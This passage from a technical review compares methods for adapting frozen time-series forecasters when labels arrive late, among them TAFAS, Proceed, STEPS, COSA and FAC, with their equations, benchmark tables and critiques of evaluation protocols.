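KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. The result is zero if the errors have the same distribution in every context. A high value suggests that adaptation is worthwhile.

The adaptation method, SOLID, selects recent windows of the series that fall in the same phase of the cycle as the current one and have similar inputs. It fine-tunes the forecaster's last layer on them for a few steps before forecasting. A fair test uses only windows whose targets have been fully observed by the time of the forecast. Updating only one layer limits how much a few noisy examples can harm the forecaster.

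Chen and colleagues tested SOLID with seven forecasters on eight datasets. The average improvement was between 8.7% and 15.1% where their measure indicated a strong shift, and between 0.3% and 6.3% elsewhere. The measure correctly identified which cases needed adaptation 89.3% of the time.

These gains are relative to a frozen model, so they don't show whether similar windows are better than the newest matured example. Zhao and Shen compared the two using a variant of SOLID that keeps its updates and trains every layer. With an older convolutional forecaster, similar windows gave a lower error in 14 of 15 comparisons. With PatchTST, they gave a lower error in only 5 of 15, and on ETTh2 at 24 steps their error was 2.648, compared with 2.092 for the newest example.

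SOLID fails when similar inputs no longer lead to similar outcomes. In the first days of the French lockdown, the windows that best matched a cold Tuesday in March were from before the lockdown, and fine-tuning on them would have reinforced forecasts that were too high.

### Estimating the missing drift

Another approach is to learn from the newest usable label and then correct for whatever has changed since. The drifting-error example shows how much this could gain. With r = 0.97 and a delay of 24 steps, the shrunk correction leaves an average squared error of 0.77V. Suppose the current inputs give a noisy reading of the current error, and a correction based on that reading alone leaves 0.6V. If the noise is independent of the error and both are normally distributed, the best combination leaves W, where

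1/W = 1/(0.77V) + 1/(0.6V) − 1/V

This gives W = 0.51V, which is better than either source alone. At a delay of one step, labels alone leave only 0.06V and the inputs add almost nothing. At 48 steps W is 0.58V, so nearly all the benefit comes from the inputs. The calculation fails if the inputs are misleading, because their errors are then not independent noise.

Zhao and Shen's method, Proceed, estimates the change with small neural networks. At each time t it does the following:

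1. It takes one gradient step on the newest example with a complete target, from time t − H.
2. One network summarises that example, including its target, as a vector c_old. Another summarises the current inputs as c_new. The estimated drift is c_new − c_old.
3. A third network converts the drift into scaling factors. The weight in row i and column j of a layer is multiplied by α_i β_j.
4. The forecaster makes its forecast with the rescaled weights, and the program then discards the scaling.

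The factors keep the adjustment small enough to learn, since a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs has 262,144 weights but needs only 1,024 factors. Zhao and Shen train the three networks before deployment by pairing examples from different times in the historical data, which produces many artificial drifts with known correct answers.

Proceed had the lowest error, or tied for it, in 44 of 45 combinations of forecaster, dataset and horizon. Comparing it with step 1 alone is more revealing, because step 1 uses delayed labels but no more recent data. The table gives the MSE for PatchTST, averaged over horizons of 24, 48 and 96 steps.

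| Dataset | Frozen | Delayed labels only | Proceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh2 | 4.387 | 3.765 | 3.468 |
| ETTm1 | 0.681 | 0.576 | 0.554 |
| Weather | 1.021 | 0.992 | 0.986 |
| Electricity | 5.064 | 4.899 | 4.732 |
| Traffic | 0.389 | 0.385 | 0.356 |

Delayed labels produced most of the improvement on the two transformer datasets, but nearly all of the improvement on traffic came from the second stage. With iTransformer, the second stage also contributed more than the labels on weather and electricity. Some of the second stage's contribution may come from Proceed's extra training and parameters, since the comparison doesn't separate their effect from that of the information in the current inputs.

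The benefit did not always grow with the delay. For PatchTST on ETTh2, Proceed's error was 17% lower than with delayed labels alone at 24 steps, but only 4% lower at 96. A longer delay leaves more drift to correct, but evidently the inputs do not always show enough of it.

Proceed assumes that a change in the inputs calls for the same adjustment now as it did in the historical data. Zhao and Shen support this with a plot for ETTm1, in which many of the new conditions lie outside the historical range but most of the changes between conditions lie within it. Their proof that the adjustment can reduce the error assumes that the adjusted weights are closer to the best ones, which is the point in doubt. On the first morning of a lockdown, for example, recent demand would still look ordinary, so the estimated drift would be close to zero. A few days later, the fall in demand might look like the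 start of a holiday, and Proceed would apply whatever adjustment had worked for holidays.

### Correcting the features

A forecaster can also adjust its internal features instead of its weights. Huang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Online Time Series Prediction Using Feature Adjustment*, split it into an encoder, which turns the inputs into features z_t, and a prediction head g, which turns the features into a forecast. Their method, ADAPT-Z, adds a correction δ_t:

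forecast = g(z_t + δ_t)

The simplest way to find δ_t is gradient descent on the errors of matured forecasts, but that correction is always at least H steps out of date. ADAPT-Z instead uses a small network to compute the correction from the current features and the gradients from the latest matured forecasts. Because the current features are available without delay, the correction can respond to current conditions. The network trains on validation data before deployment and continues to learn from targets as they mature.

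Across 13 datasets, ADAPT-Z reduced the frozen models' average MSE by between 0.98% (exchange rates) and 12.61% (solar power). Using a forecaster called SOFTS, Huang and colleagues then tested ADAPT-Z without past gradients as an input, and separately without current features. On the solar data, MSE was 0.0862 for the frozen model, 0.0791 for the full method, 0.0794 without past gradients and 0.0839 without current features. Removing the current features raised MSE more than removing the past gradients on all 13 datasets. The version without gradient inputs still needed labels, because it continued to train on the true values once they arrived.

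Another experiment froze every parameter during deployment but still supplied the past gradients as inputs. On ETTm1 with iTransformer, this gave an MSE of 0.2104, compared with 0.2309 for the original model and 0.1948 with continued updates. The first two figures are not strictly comparable, since the adapted version had three extra rounds of training. Even so, they suggest that a model can learn in advance how to use revealed errors, without changing its weights when those errors arrive.

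Huang and colleagues report that their method has lower errors than Proceed and SOLID on every dataset. However, they prepared Proceed using only the validation data, to match their own method, whereas Zhao and Shen designed it to learn from the much larger training set. The result doesn't show which method is better when each has the data it was designed for.

ADAPT-Z depends on the features containing the cause of the shift. If the same features require one correction before a lockdown and another after it, only matured targets can show the difference. The best layer to correct also varies between datasets, and Huang and colleagues have no rule for choosing it in advance. Correcting the raw inputs gave an average MSE of 0.1315 over five datasets, worse than the 0.1150 of the unadapted model.

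### Pseudo-labels on a temporary copy

DT-GOL (Wang, You and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar combination to two-class classification of streaming tabular data, where some values may be missing. It first converts all the features to a common scale and fills in the missing values. It then links each recent example to its nearest neighbour in a denser region of the data, and spreads labels along these links from the labelled examples to the unlabelled ones.

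The resulting pseudo-labels are probabilities that combine the classifier's prediction, a typical prediction for that class and the labels of neighbouring examples, with more weight on whichever is most certain. A permanent learner trains only on true labels as they arrive. At every step, DT-GOL copies this learner, trains the copy on the pseudo-labels and averages the two learners' predictions. It then discards the copy, so mistakes in the pseudo-labels cannot build up.

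This separation mattered more than the pseudo-labels themselves. Averaged over ten real datasets, the full method was 72.5% accurate. Accuracy fell to 70.2% without pseudo-labels, and to 68.7% with a single learner in place of the two, which let pseudo-labels affect the permanent model.

Wang, You and colleagues also tested the replay method of Botos and colleagues. On seven of the ten real datasets, it made more errors than FOBOS, an older online learner that updates only once labels arrive. Replay relies on a network whose features place similar pictures close together. Small tables with missing values have no comparable features, so replay's success on CGLM may not carry over to other kinds of data.

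DT-GOL assumes that neighbouring examples have the same label and that labels from before a shift are still a good starting point. If the correct labels changed but the inputs still formed the same groups, DT-GOL would spread the old labels through those groups. Wang, You and colleagues measured accuracy on an artificial stream after a sudden change, before any new labels had arrived. DT-GOL averaged 63.9%, the same as OVFM, which uses no pseudo-labels. Its worst drop in accuracy was 12.7 points, against 21.3 for OVFM, so in this test the fresh inputs made the transition smoother without raising average accuracy.

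## Learning from a partly revealed target

Forecasters have another source of recent information, because the target of a forecast arrives one value at a time. A week into a 30-day forecast of electricity consumption, the operator already knows the first seven true values. A method that waits for the complete target doesn't use them for another 23 days. Kim and colleagues' method, TAFAS, trains on this partially observed ground truth and then corrects the forecast for the remaining 23 days.

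### How TAFAS works

Take a frozen model that reads the last 96 hours of demand, forecasts the next 96, and issues a new forecast every hour. TAFAS runs in cycles:

1. It subtracts the mean from the 96 inputs and applies a Fourier transform, which breaks the series down into waves that complete one, two, three or more cycles within the window. If there are several variables, it uses the one whose waves have the most total power.
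2. It picks the strongest wave. If that wave completes f cycles in L inputs, its period is p = L/f, rounded up. Here L is 96 and a daily rhythm gives f = 4, so p is 24.
3. It waits 24 hours while the model goes on forecasting. The batch then holds 25 forecasts, and the first 24 values of the oldest one are known.
4. It updates two modules around the frozen model by gradient descent. The loss is the MSE on those 24 values plus the MSE on the latest earlier batch whose targets have all matured.
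5. It recomputes all 25 forecasts with the updated modules. Hours that have already passed keep their original forecasts, and only the hours still to come get new ones.

For a 24-hour forecast, a 24-hour wait would reveal the whole target, so the method is mainly of interest for longer horizons.

One module corrects the inputs and the other corrects the outputs. For a single variable with inputs x, the input module computes

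x′ = x + tanh(α)(Wx + b)

where W is an L × L matrix and b a vector of length L. The gate tanh(α) always lies between −1 and 1 and sets how much of the correction gets through. The output module has the same form, with H in place of L. W and b start at zero, so the modules change nothing at first. The gate has to start above zero, because if the gate and the correction were both zero, both gradients would be zero too and the module would never learn.

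These modules have many parameters at long horizons. For a horizon of 720 steps, the output module has 720² + 720 + 1 = 519,121 parameters per variable, and Wang and colleagues count 3.7 million in total for a dataset with seven variables.

### How long to wait

A short wait reveals few values, and their errors may be mostly noise. A long wait gives a better estimate but leaves less of the forecast to correct. Suppose, as an invented example, that a 30-day forecast is wrong by a constant e = 1 every day, plus independent noise with standard deviation σ = 2. After p days, an adapter subtracts the average error so far from the remaining days. On average, this lowers the total squared error by

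(H − p)(e² − σ²/p)

| Wait in days | 2 | 4 | 7 | 11 | 20 | 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in total squared error | −28 | 0 | 9.9 | 12.1 | 8.0 | 0.9 |

The best wait is σ√H/e, or 11 days here, and a correction made after only two days does harm. TAFAS doesn't estimate e or σ. It waits for one full cycle because a shorter stretch may contain no meaningful pattern. When Kim and colleagues replaced this rule with fixed waits on ETTh1, another hourly dataset from an electricity transformer, waits that were too short or too long reduced the gain.

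The rule often gives a very long wait. On the weather data, the wait ranged from 2 to 96 steps, and on Exchange Rate from 48 to 96 days. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the most common batch had 97 forecasts, which means p = 96 and f = 1. A slow rise or fall across the window also appears mainly as a single cycle, so in many of these cases the rule may have detected a trend rather than a period.

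With an extra lag of six hours, only 18 of the 24 values are available when TAFAS updates, and with a lag of 24 hours, none are. Fentazi and colleagues saw an odd effect of this in COSA, whose released code also trains on partial targets. On ETTm1, an extra lag of 24 steps stopped these partial updates, and COSA's error fell from 1.024 to 0.901 even though its labels were older, apparently because the partial updates had done more harm than the older labels did. TAFAS's error hardly changed.

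### What TAFAS gained

Kim and colleagues tested six forecasters on seven datasets at four horizons, for a total of 168 combinations. TAFAS lowered the frozen model's MSE in 157 of them, left it unchanged to three decimals in seven and raised it in four. It reduced MSE by an average of 4.95% at 336 steps and 5.76% at 720 for iTransformer, and by 5.20% and 6.30% for DLinear, a simple linear forecaster.

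Three of the four failures and six of the seven ties were on a dataset of weekly illness counts. Its test period covers only about 193 weeks and the wait was always 36 weeks, which left time for just three or four updates.

Some gains were much larger with Chronos, a general-purpose forecaster that had not been trained on the transformer data. On ETTm1 at 96 steps, TAFAS cut the error of the middle-sized Chronos model by 45%, from 1.385 to 0.761. That is still about twice the 0.371 of a DLinear model trained normally on the same dataset and then frozen.

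These scores need some care, because they include forecasts that TAFAS revised after issuing them, while the frozen model's forecasts all count as first issued. Kim and colleagues also ran TAFAS without the revision step, using iTransformer at 720 steps:

| | Exchange Rate | ETTh1 | ETTh2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.844 | 0.786 | 0.415 |
| TAFAS without revision | 0.809 | 0.706 | 0.392 |
| TAFAS | 0.773 | 0.704 | 0.393 |

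On the two transformer datasets, the revision made almost no difference, so the improvement came from better forecasts later. On Exchange Rate, the revision accounted for about half of the improvement.

Freezing the forecaster mattered more. When Kim and colleagues updated all of iTransformer's parameters on ETTh1 instead of the added modules, the error was 0.832 in one table and 1.320 in another. They don't explain the difference, but both errors are higher than the model's error without adaptation.

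### The same values as inputs

Wang and colleagues object that by the time TAFAS can train on 24 hours of ground truth, the newest forecast in the batch already uses those hours as input. For the 72 hours that the oldest and newest forecasts both cover, an operator can therefore choose between an old forecast from a retrained module and a new forecast from recent data.

They compared the two on the steps that both cover. In batches of 97, the fresh forecast was generally more accurate than the corrected old one, and many forecasts from the middle of the batch were at least as good. This is not very surprising, since with 96 inputs and a wait of 96 steps, every input of the fresh forecast is newer than every input of the old one. Batches of 25 are a harder test because only a quarter of the inputs are new. Later forecasts still generally matched or beat the corrected earlier ones in the two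 cases they show.

So correcting an old forecast is of little use when a fresh one is available. But training on partial targets could still improve later forecasts, because the retrained modules produce those too. Wang and colleagues tested this with a version of TAFAS that learns only from matured batches. The table gives the MSE on ETTh1 for two of their five forecasters.

| Horizon | DLinear, frozen | Original TAFAS | Matured only | iTransformer, frozen | Original TAFAS | Matured only |
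|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.4695 | 0.4618 | 0.4617 | 0.4482 | 0.4398 | 0.4421 |
| 192 | 0.5213 | 0.5117 | 0.5112 | 0.5091 | 0.5017 | 0.5020 |
| 336 | 0.5659 | 0.5604 | 0.5595 | 0.5662 | 0.5643 | 0.5624 |
| 720 | 0.7117 | 0.6820 | 0.6926 | 0.7007 | 0.6591 | 0.6755 |

The original version did better in 13 of the 20 ETTh1 comparisons and in 77 of 115 across all six datasets, usually by a very small margin. Wang and colleagues conclude that effective adaptation doesn't consistently need partial targets. The comparison also somewhat favoured the original version, because its score includes revised forecasts, while the matured-only version could have issued all its forecasts on time.

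However, adaptation reduces error only slightly, so a small difference in error can be a large share of the gain. At 720 steps, the matured-only version kept 64% of the original's gain with DLinear and 61% with iTransformer. The largest gaps were on Exchange Rate at 336 days. With a forecaster called FreTS, the error there was 0.324 for the frozen model, 0.295 for the original and 0.318 for the matured-only version.

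Waiting is especially harmful on that dataset. A batch of 97 forecasts with a 336-day horizon takes 432 days to mature, and the test has only about 1,180 forecasts, one per day. The matured-only version therefore had nothing to learn from for more than a third of the test. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that waiting for a whole batch adds delay, and suggest using each target as soon as it matures.

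Later methods differ on whether to adapt before the full target is available. *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) keeps the mixture of partial and complete targets but uses smaller modules. *Correction-space Cross-variate Interaction for Test-time Adaptation in Time Series Forecasting* (Deng, Pechenizkiy and Deng, 2026) updates only after the full horizon has passed.

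### When a forecast has to be revised in place

The objection assumes that the operator can make a fresh forecast at any time. A utility that buys a 30-day forecast once a month can't. After a week it has the supplier's numbers and seven true values, and the errors on those seven days are its only new evidence about the other 23. TAFAS has to run the forecaster again, so it would not help this utility, but a method that corrects only the outputs could.

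A fresh forecast also repeats any mistake in the relation the model learned, as forecasts from EDF's frozen model did during the lockdown. In such a case, even a few days of ground truth may be more useful as targets than as inputs.

Partial targets may also be the only ones available. At a horizon of 720 days on Exchange Rate, hardly any batch can receive its full target before the test data end, so Wang and colleagues left this horizon out. Nearly all of TAFAS's gain there must therefore come from partial targets. Kim and colleagues report that TAFAS reduced DLinear's error from 0.837 to 0.711, but when Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) reran the test in *STEPS*, the error fell only from 0.887 to 0.876, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

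### Spreading known errors along the forecast

Liu and colleagues' method, STEPS, corrects the outputs of a frozen forecaster without training anything during use. It treats the known errors as the start of a curve and extends it smoothly, keeping the sum of squared differences between neighbouring errors small.

Taken literally, this problem has a trivial solution. When the errors are known only at one end, the smoothest continuation repeats the last known error all the way to the horizon, and one noisy reading would then shift the entire forecast. STEPS uses a more cautious version, which adds up several corrections:

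1. It removes any straight-line trend from the known errors and spreads the rest forward using the matrix (DᵀD + αI)⁻¹, where D takes differences between neighbouring steps. With the default α of 0.15, the effect shrinks by a factor of about 0.68 per step, so only 2% is left after ten steps.
2. It adds a constant shift in proportion to the average known error. The default settings limit this to 27.5% of the average. If the forecast has been 1 gigawatt too low so far, the shift adds at most 0.275 gigawatts to each remaining hour.
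3. It adds the output of a small neural network, trained before deployment, whose inputs include a running average of the errors in earlier, completed forecasts. This part gains weight towards the end of the horizon.
4. It limits the total correction to a fixed size.

Liu and colleagues tested STEPS with very little evidence by revealing the true values for only the first three steps of a 96-step DLinear forecast. They scored the corrected forecast on steps 4 to 27 and 73 to 96. The table gives the reduction in MSE compared with the frozen model, with negative numbers where the error rose.

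| Dataset | STEPS, steps 4–27 | STEPS, steps 73–96 | TAFAS, steps 4–27 | TAFAS, steps 73–96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.5% | 2.2% | −29.9% | −32.2% |
| ETTh2 | 7.0% | 5.4% | −7.0% | −13.1% |
| ETTm1 | 14.5% | −0.7% | 9.5% | −16.9% |
| ETTm2 | 14.3% | −2.1% | 6.7% | −13.1% |
| Exchange Rate | 7.2% | 6.2% | 19.2% | 10.4% |
| Weather | 9.3% | 2.9% | 8.5% | −7.6% |

STEPS improved forecasts for the near steps in all six datasets and did little harm to those for distant steps. This fits its design, which lets three errors shift the distant steps only slightly. The TAFAS results show that adapting after a short wait can be harmful, although TAFAS would normally wait for a full cycle.

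The results for the competing methods are doubtful. TAFAS and COSA have different designs, yet their errors in this test agree to three or four decimals on most datasets. In another test in the same paper, COSA's error was more than four times the frozen model's, even with clean data. Liu and colleagues also didn't compare STEPS with a fresh forecast that takes the three values as inputs, the comparison needed to answer Wang and colleagues' objection.

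In the main experiment, with four forecasters, six datasets and four horizons, STEPS reduced the frozen models' error by 26.8% on average. This figure is hard to interpret because Liu and colleagues don't state whether the score leaves out the steps whose true values STEPS had already received. If it includes them, part of the gain comes from correcting forecasts for times that had already passed.

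Most of the gain at long horizons also has little to do with the partly revealed target. With DLinear at 720 steps, the full method reduced the error by 28.4%, but spreading the known errors forward reduced it by only 4.8% on its own. The rest depends on the network and its record of past errors. Liu and colleagues write that this record contains only forecasts with fully observed targets. On Exchange Rate at 720 days, STEPS cut DLinear's error by more than half, even though no such forecast exists for the first 90% of the test. Either the network learned nearly all of this correction before deployment, or the record included errors from forecasts before their targets were fully observed.

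Wrong readings are another risk, because a partial target contains the newest values, which the operator has had the least time to check. Liu and colleagues replaced some of the revealed values with extreme outliers in 96-step DLinear forecasts for the transformer datasets. The frozen model's error was 0.308. The error for TAFAS rose from 0.283 with clean values to 0.367 with 5% outliers. The error for STEPS rose from 0.227 with clean values to 0.290 with 10% outliers, still better than the frozen model, and to 0.356 with 20%. A grid company could wait for checked readings instead, but it would lose some of the time that partial targets save.

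Accurate readings can mislead too if conditions change partway through the forecast, as when a lockdown begins on day eight of 30.

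## Correction modules trained on revealed targets

A revealed target shows how wrong an old forecast was, but not which part of the forecasting system to change. An operator could retrain the whole forecaster, add a small module that corrects its inputs or outputs, or run a second forecaster beside it and combine their forecasts. Most recent methods leave the original forecaster frozen.

### Why the forecaster stays frozen

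The main reason for training only a small module is that a few days of targets provide little evidence for updating a whole model. *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) warns that online updates can become unstable when they respond to noise, passing fluctuations or anomalous readings. Keeping the updates inside a small module limits the damage from such instability.

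*Lightweight Online Adaption for Time Series Foundation Model Forecasts* (Lee, Toner and colleagues, 2025) gives further reasons, specific to foundation models, against updating the forecaster itself. Foundation models are large forecasters trained on many datasets so that they can forecast a new series without further training. Updating one whenever data arrive is often too slow on the available hardware, which may be a single ordinary processor. Training on recent data can also make a neural network forget older patterns, and prolonged training can reduce its ability to learn anything new. The usual remedies require retraining on a lot of old data.

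A separate module is also easy to undo, because switching it off restores the original forecasts exactly.

Freezing the original model is not always necessary. Fine-tuning the whole French demand model worked about as well as adjusting ten correction factors, but it was an additive model, which is much simpler than a neural network.

### How strong a correction can be

Liang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Forecast After the Forecast*, work out when a correction to a frozen model's output helps. Let e be the truth minus the frozen forecast, g the proposed correction and k its strength. The average squared error after the correction is

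E‖e − kg‖² = E‖e‖² − 2k E⟨e, g⟩ + k² E‖g‖²

This is lower than the frozen model's error when

0 < k < 2E⟨e, g⟩ / E‖g‖²

So a crude correction can help if it points in the direction of the error on average and is weak enough. If g is the newest known error, and errors d steps apart have correlation r^d, the upper limit on the correction's strength is 2r^d, as in the drifting-error example. Liang and colleagues' module learns from training data before deployment, but the formula applies to any output correction.

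The effect of an input correction is harder to predict, because the frozen model transforms it. A small change to the inputs can change the forecast a lot if the model is sensitive to them. Training an input module by gradient descent also requires derivatives through the frozen model, which aren't available if the operator can reach the model only through a vendor's interface. However, correcting the inputs can remove some faults at the source. If a new meter reads 5% high, for instance, rescaling its readings gives the model the kind of data it was trained on.

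### Smaller matrices: PETSA

Most later designs follow TAFAS, which places gated modules before and after the forecaster. These modules use full matrices, so with 96 inputs and 96 outputs, each has 9,313 parameters per variable. On a dataset with seven variables, the two modules have 130,382 parameters in total.

PETSA, introduced in *Accurate Parameter-Efficient Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting*, replaces each full matrix with the product of two thin ones:

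x′ = x + tanh(α ⊙ x)AB + b

Here ⊙ means elementwise multiplication, A has r columns and B has r rows. The published parameter counts correspond to r = 16, so apart from the fixed term b, every correction combines only 16 shapes, which the module learns from the revealed targets. The tanh limits the influence of extreme readings because its value stays between −1 and 1.

PETSA has a three-part loss:

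- The Huber loss is half the squared error for errors below 0.5 and grows only linearly above that. An error of 4 contributes 1.875, where half the squared error would be 8.
- The frequency loss compares the Fourier transforms of the forecast and the truth, so that the forecast keeps the right daily and weekly rhythms.
- The patch loss compares correlations, means and variances over short stretches of the series.

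PETSA applies this loss on the same schedule as TAFAS. Its developers report errors similar to or lower than those of TAFAS in most comparisons, with up to 33 times fewer parameters. Its accuracy advantage seems to depend on the test. When Wang and colleagues let both methods learn only from matured targets, PETSA had the lower error in just 7 of 40 comparisons on ETTh1 and ETTh2. Their test used the settings in the released code, which may suit the original schedule better.

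### Update strength that follows the shift: DynaTTA

A fixed learning rate is too low after a sudden change and too high in stable periods. Grover and Etemad's DynaTTA, presented in *Shift-Aware Test Time Adaptation and Benchmarking for Time-Series Forecasting*, adjusts the rate to the size of the shift. DynaTTA also has a gate that controls how much the learned correction affects the forecast.

According to *RG-TTA* (2026), which proposes a controller that can be combined with DynaTTA, the learning rate depends on three measurements:

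- how unusual the latest forecast error is compared with earlier ones;
- how far the model's internal features are from those of recent inputs;
- how far they are from a stored set of representative inputs.

DynaTTA uses a sigmoid function to turn the forecast error and two feature distances into a learning rate between fixed limits. The forecast error is only available once the labels arrive, but the feature distances are available immediately. On the first day of a lockdown, DynaTTA could therefore raise its learning rate before any target revealed the change, provided that the inputs already looked unusual. It would still have only old targets to learn from, so a higher rate would make it learn the outdated relation between inputs and targets faster.

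DynaTTA smooths the rate over time, which is a disadvantage in short deployments. In the *RG-TTA* experiments, each run had ten batches, and the smoothed rate stayed below an ordinary fixed rate for the first five or six.

Published descriptions differ on what DynaTTA corrects. Fentazi and colleagues, who ran the released code, say it corrects only the inputs, whereas Im and Kwon describe modules for both the inputs and the outputs. Im and Kwon also had trouble reproducing its results.

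### One correction at the output: COSA

Im and Kwon's COSA corrects only the forecast. For a frozen forecast ŷ, it computes

ŷ′ = ŷ + tanh(g)(W[ŷ ; c] + b)

The vector c summarises recent ground truth. By default it contains ten averages, each over one batch of observed values, so with hourly data and batches of 48 it covers the last 20 days. The brackets mean that COSA places ŷ and c end to end before multiplying them by W. If demand has been falling for two weeks, c shows the fall, and COSA can learn weights in W that lower the forecast accordingly.

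TAFAS and COSA both initially produce the same forecasts as the frozen model. TAFAS starts with an open gate and a correction of zero, while COSA starts with a closed gate (g = 0) and small random weights.

For each new batch of revealed targets, COSA resets the learning rate to its maximum and takes a few gradient steps, halving the rate whenever the loss rises from one step to the next. The gate multiplies a linear output by tanh(g), which lies between −1 and 1. Because the linear output has no fixed limit, neither does the correction, although Im and Kwon argue that the range of tanh(g) keeps it bounded. Only the loss's penalty on large weights discourages large corrections.

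In Im and Kwon's tests, the single linear layer was 5.7% more accurate than a two-layer network. COSA's protocol is disputed, but both versions used the same update rule, so this comparison is safer evidence than the total gain.

Leaving out the input module saves few parameters at long horizons. By Im and Kwon's formula, COSA needs H(H + 10) + H + 1 parameters per variable, which grows with the square of the horizon H. Leaving out the module does make forecasting faster, with COSA taking 1.25 milliseconds per batch and TAFAS 10.96. COSA takes slightly longer to learn, at 80 milliseconds per batch compared with 73 for TAFAS.

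### Correction by frequency: FAC

Wang and colleagues examined the corrections that TAFAS and PETSA make and found that their strength changed only gradually from one frequency to the next, even though PETSA has a frequency term in its loss. They designed Frequency-Aware Calibration (FAC) to adjust each frequency separately. For a forecast ŷ, it computes

ŷ′ = ŷ + tanh(α) · F⁻¹(F(ŷ) ⊙ W + B)

where F is the Fourier transform and F⁻¹ its inverse. A module of the same form corrects the inputs. Each entry of W is a complex number, which can change both the height of a wave and its timing.

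Suppose the daily wave in a 96-hour demand forecast is 10% too small and peaks an hour late. An hour is one twenty-fourth of a cycle, or 15 degrees, so the correction multiplies the wave's Fourier coefficient by 1.1 and rotates it by 15 degrees. FAC can do this by changing one complex number, whereas TAFAS would have to spread the same change over a 96 × 96 matrix.

The additive term B can supply a wave that is missing from the forecast, but the wave's position is set relative to the start of the forecast rather than the time of day. If the company issues a new forecast every hour, the same B adds its peak an hour later each time. B therefore suits errors that depend on how far ahead the company is forecasting.

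The table gives parameter counts for datasets with seven variables. I calculated COSA's from its formula, and the others come from Wang and colleagues.

| Method | Where it acts | Main component | Parameters, 96 steps | Parameters, 720 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAFAS | Inputs and outputs | A full matrix per variable | 130,382 | 3,699,038 |
| COSA | Outputs | A full matrix per variable | 71,911 | 3,684,247 |
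| PETSA | Inputs and outputs | Two thin matrices, one of them shared | 25,934 | 110,174 |
| FAC | Inputs and outputs | Two complex numbers per frequency and variable | 2,758 | 11,494 |

FAC learns only from matured batches. Wang and colleagues compared it with TAFAS and PETSA under that rule, using the newest matured batch for each update. Some of the MSEs were:

| Dataset, forecaster and horizon | Frozen | TAFAS | PETSA | FAC |
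|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, DLinear, 96 | 0.4695 | 0.4617 | 0.4613 | 0.4554 |
| ETTh2, FreTS, 720 | 0.4118 | 0.3814 | 0.3968 | 0.3788 |
| ETTm1, PatchTST, 96 | 0.4041 | 0.3826 | 0.3817 | 0.3530 |
| Exchange Rate, OLS, 336 | 0.3225 | 0.2846 | 0.3058 | 0.2924 |
| ETTh1, PatchTST, 720 | 0.7112 | 0.6807 | 0.7019 | 0.7096 |

(OLS is a linear forecaster fitted by ordinary least squares.) On ETTh1 and ETTh2 together, FAC had the lowest error in 32 of 40 comparisons and tied for it in one, though many of the margins were small. Its weakest results were on ETTh1 at 720 steps, where TAFAS did better with three of the five forecasters and FAC hardly improved on the frozen PatchTST model.

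These results suggest that most of TAFAS's parameters are unnecessary. However, FAC ran more slowly than TAFAS in some settings because the Fourier transforms take time.

### Sharing corrections across variables: DBCM and CoRE

A grid company may forecast demand for several regions at once. The methods above mostly learn a separate correction for each variable, so after a lockdown they would have to learn the same fall in demand separately for each region. Jeon et al. and Deng et al. try to learn such shared changes jointly.

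Jeon and colleagues first checked how much the frozen models' errors have in common across variables. They stacked the errors for all variables and measured how much of the variation lay along a few shared directions. For ETTh1, which has seven variables, three directions accounted for 94.7% of the variation, compared with 43% if the errors were spread evenly. The share was even higher for the Weather data and lowest for Exchange Rate, at 85.7%. However, a high share could also mean that one or two variables simply had much larger errors than the others.

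The DBCM module first mixes the variables and then sums two corrections, one from a full matrix that all variables share and one from a pair of thin matrices specific to each variable. A further, input-dependent gate strengthens parts of the combined correction. Its developers compared the main directions of each method's corrections with those of the errors, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and random directions score 0.246. DBCM scored 0.774 and TAFAS 0.671. A version of TAFAS with one shared module scored 0.723, so sharing accounts for about half of the difference.

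Deng and colleagues ask what the variables should share. Suppose the forecast for region A is 2 gigawatts too high, the forecast for region B is right, and a module adds half of A's forecast to B's. A's error then moves B's forecast by 1 gigawatt, and the company will not find out until the target arrives. Their method, CoRE, leaves the forecasts alone and mixes only the corrections. A separate adapter, COSA by default, produces a correction Δ for each variable, and CoRE changes it to

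Δ′ = Δ + g · U tanh(V[Δ ; Δ̄])

where Δ̄ is the average correction over all variables, U and V are small matrices that all variables share, and g is a gate for each variable. The gate depends on how the current inputs divide between slow and fast fluctuations.

CoRE can still spread a mistake, since a correction that is right for one region may be wrong for another. Deng and colleagues prove that mixing forecasts gives errors a direct path between variables, but they don't prove that mixing corrections is more accurate. Their experiments support that claim at longer horizons. With DLinear at 336 steps, mixing corrections reduced the frozen model's error by 33.3%, compared with 19.8% when the same architecture was applied to forecasts. At 96 steps, the reductions were similar.

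CoRE's error was 10.6% lower than COSA's on average. Extra parameters don't explain the gain, because a version of COSA with as many added parameters but no sharing improved by only 1%. Compared with the frozen models, CoRE reduced the error by 25.8%, which implies that COSA alone reduced it by roughly 17%, about the gain Im and Kwon published. Deng and colleagues state that every update waits for the full horizon, but the dispute over timing matters less for comparisons between versions of the same adapter.

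### Recursive least squares

All the adapters above learn by gradient descent and need a learning rate. A linear correction can do without one, because least squares has an exact solution that a program can update as each label arrives. Let x be a vector of features, y the true value, w the weights and wᵀx the corrected forecast. Recursive least squares (RLS) updates the weights in three steps:

gain = Px / (λ + xᵀPx)

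w ← w + gain · (y − wᵀx)

P ← (P − gain · xᵀP) / λ

The matrix P measures how uncertain the weights still are, and λ is the forgetting factor.

With a single feature x = 2, weight w = 1, target y = 3, P = 1 and forgetting factor λ = 0.99, the forecast is 2 and the error is 1. The gain is 2/(0.99 + 4) = 0.40, which raises the weight to 1.40 and the forecast to 2.80. P falls to (1 − 0.80)/0.99 = 0.20. If the same example arrives again, the gain is only 0.22, because the weight is now estimated from more data.

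If the feature x is 2 and the error is 1, a gradient step on half the squared error adds 2η to the weight, where η is the learning rate. The remaining error is 1 − 4η, so any η above 0.5 makes the error larger. With x = 20, the limit on η would be 0.005. RLS divides by the size of the feature, so it cannot overshoot the newest example in this way. Fentazi and colleagues tried twelve settings for gradient-trained linear correctors, and between three and eleven diverged in every combination of dataset and forecaster.

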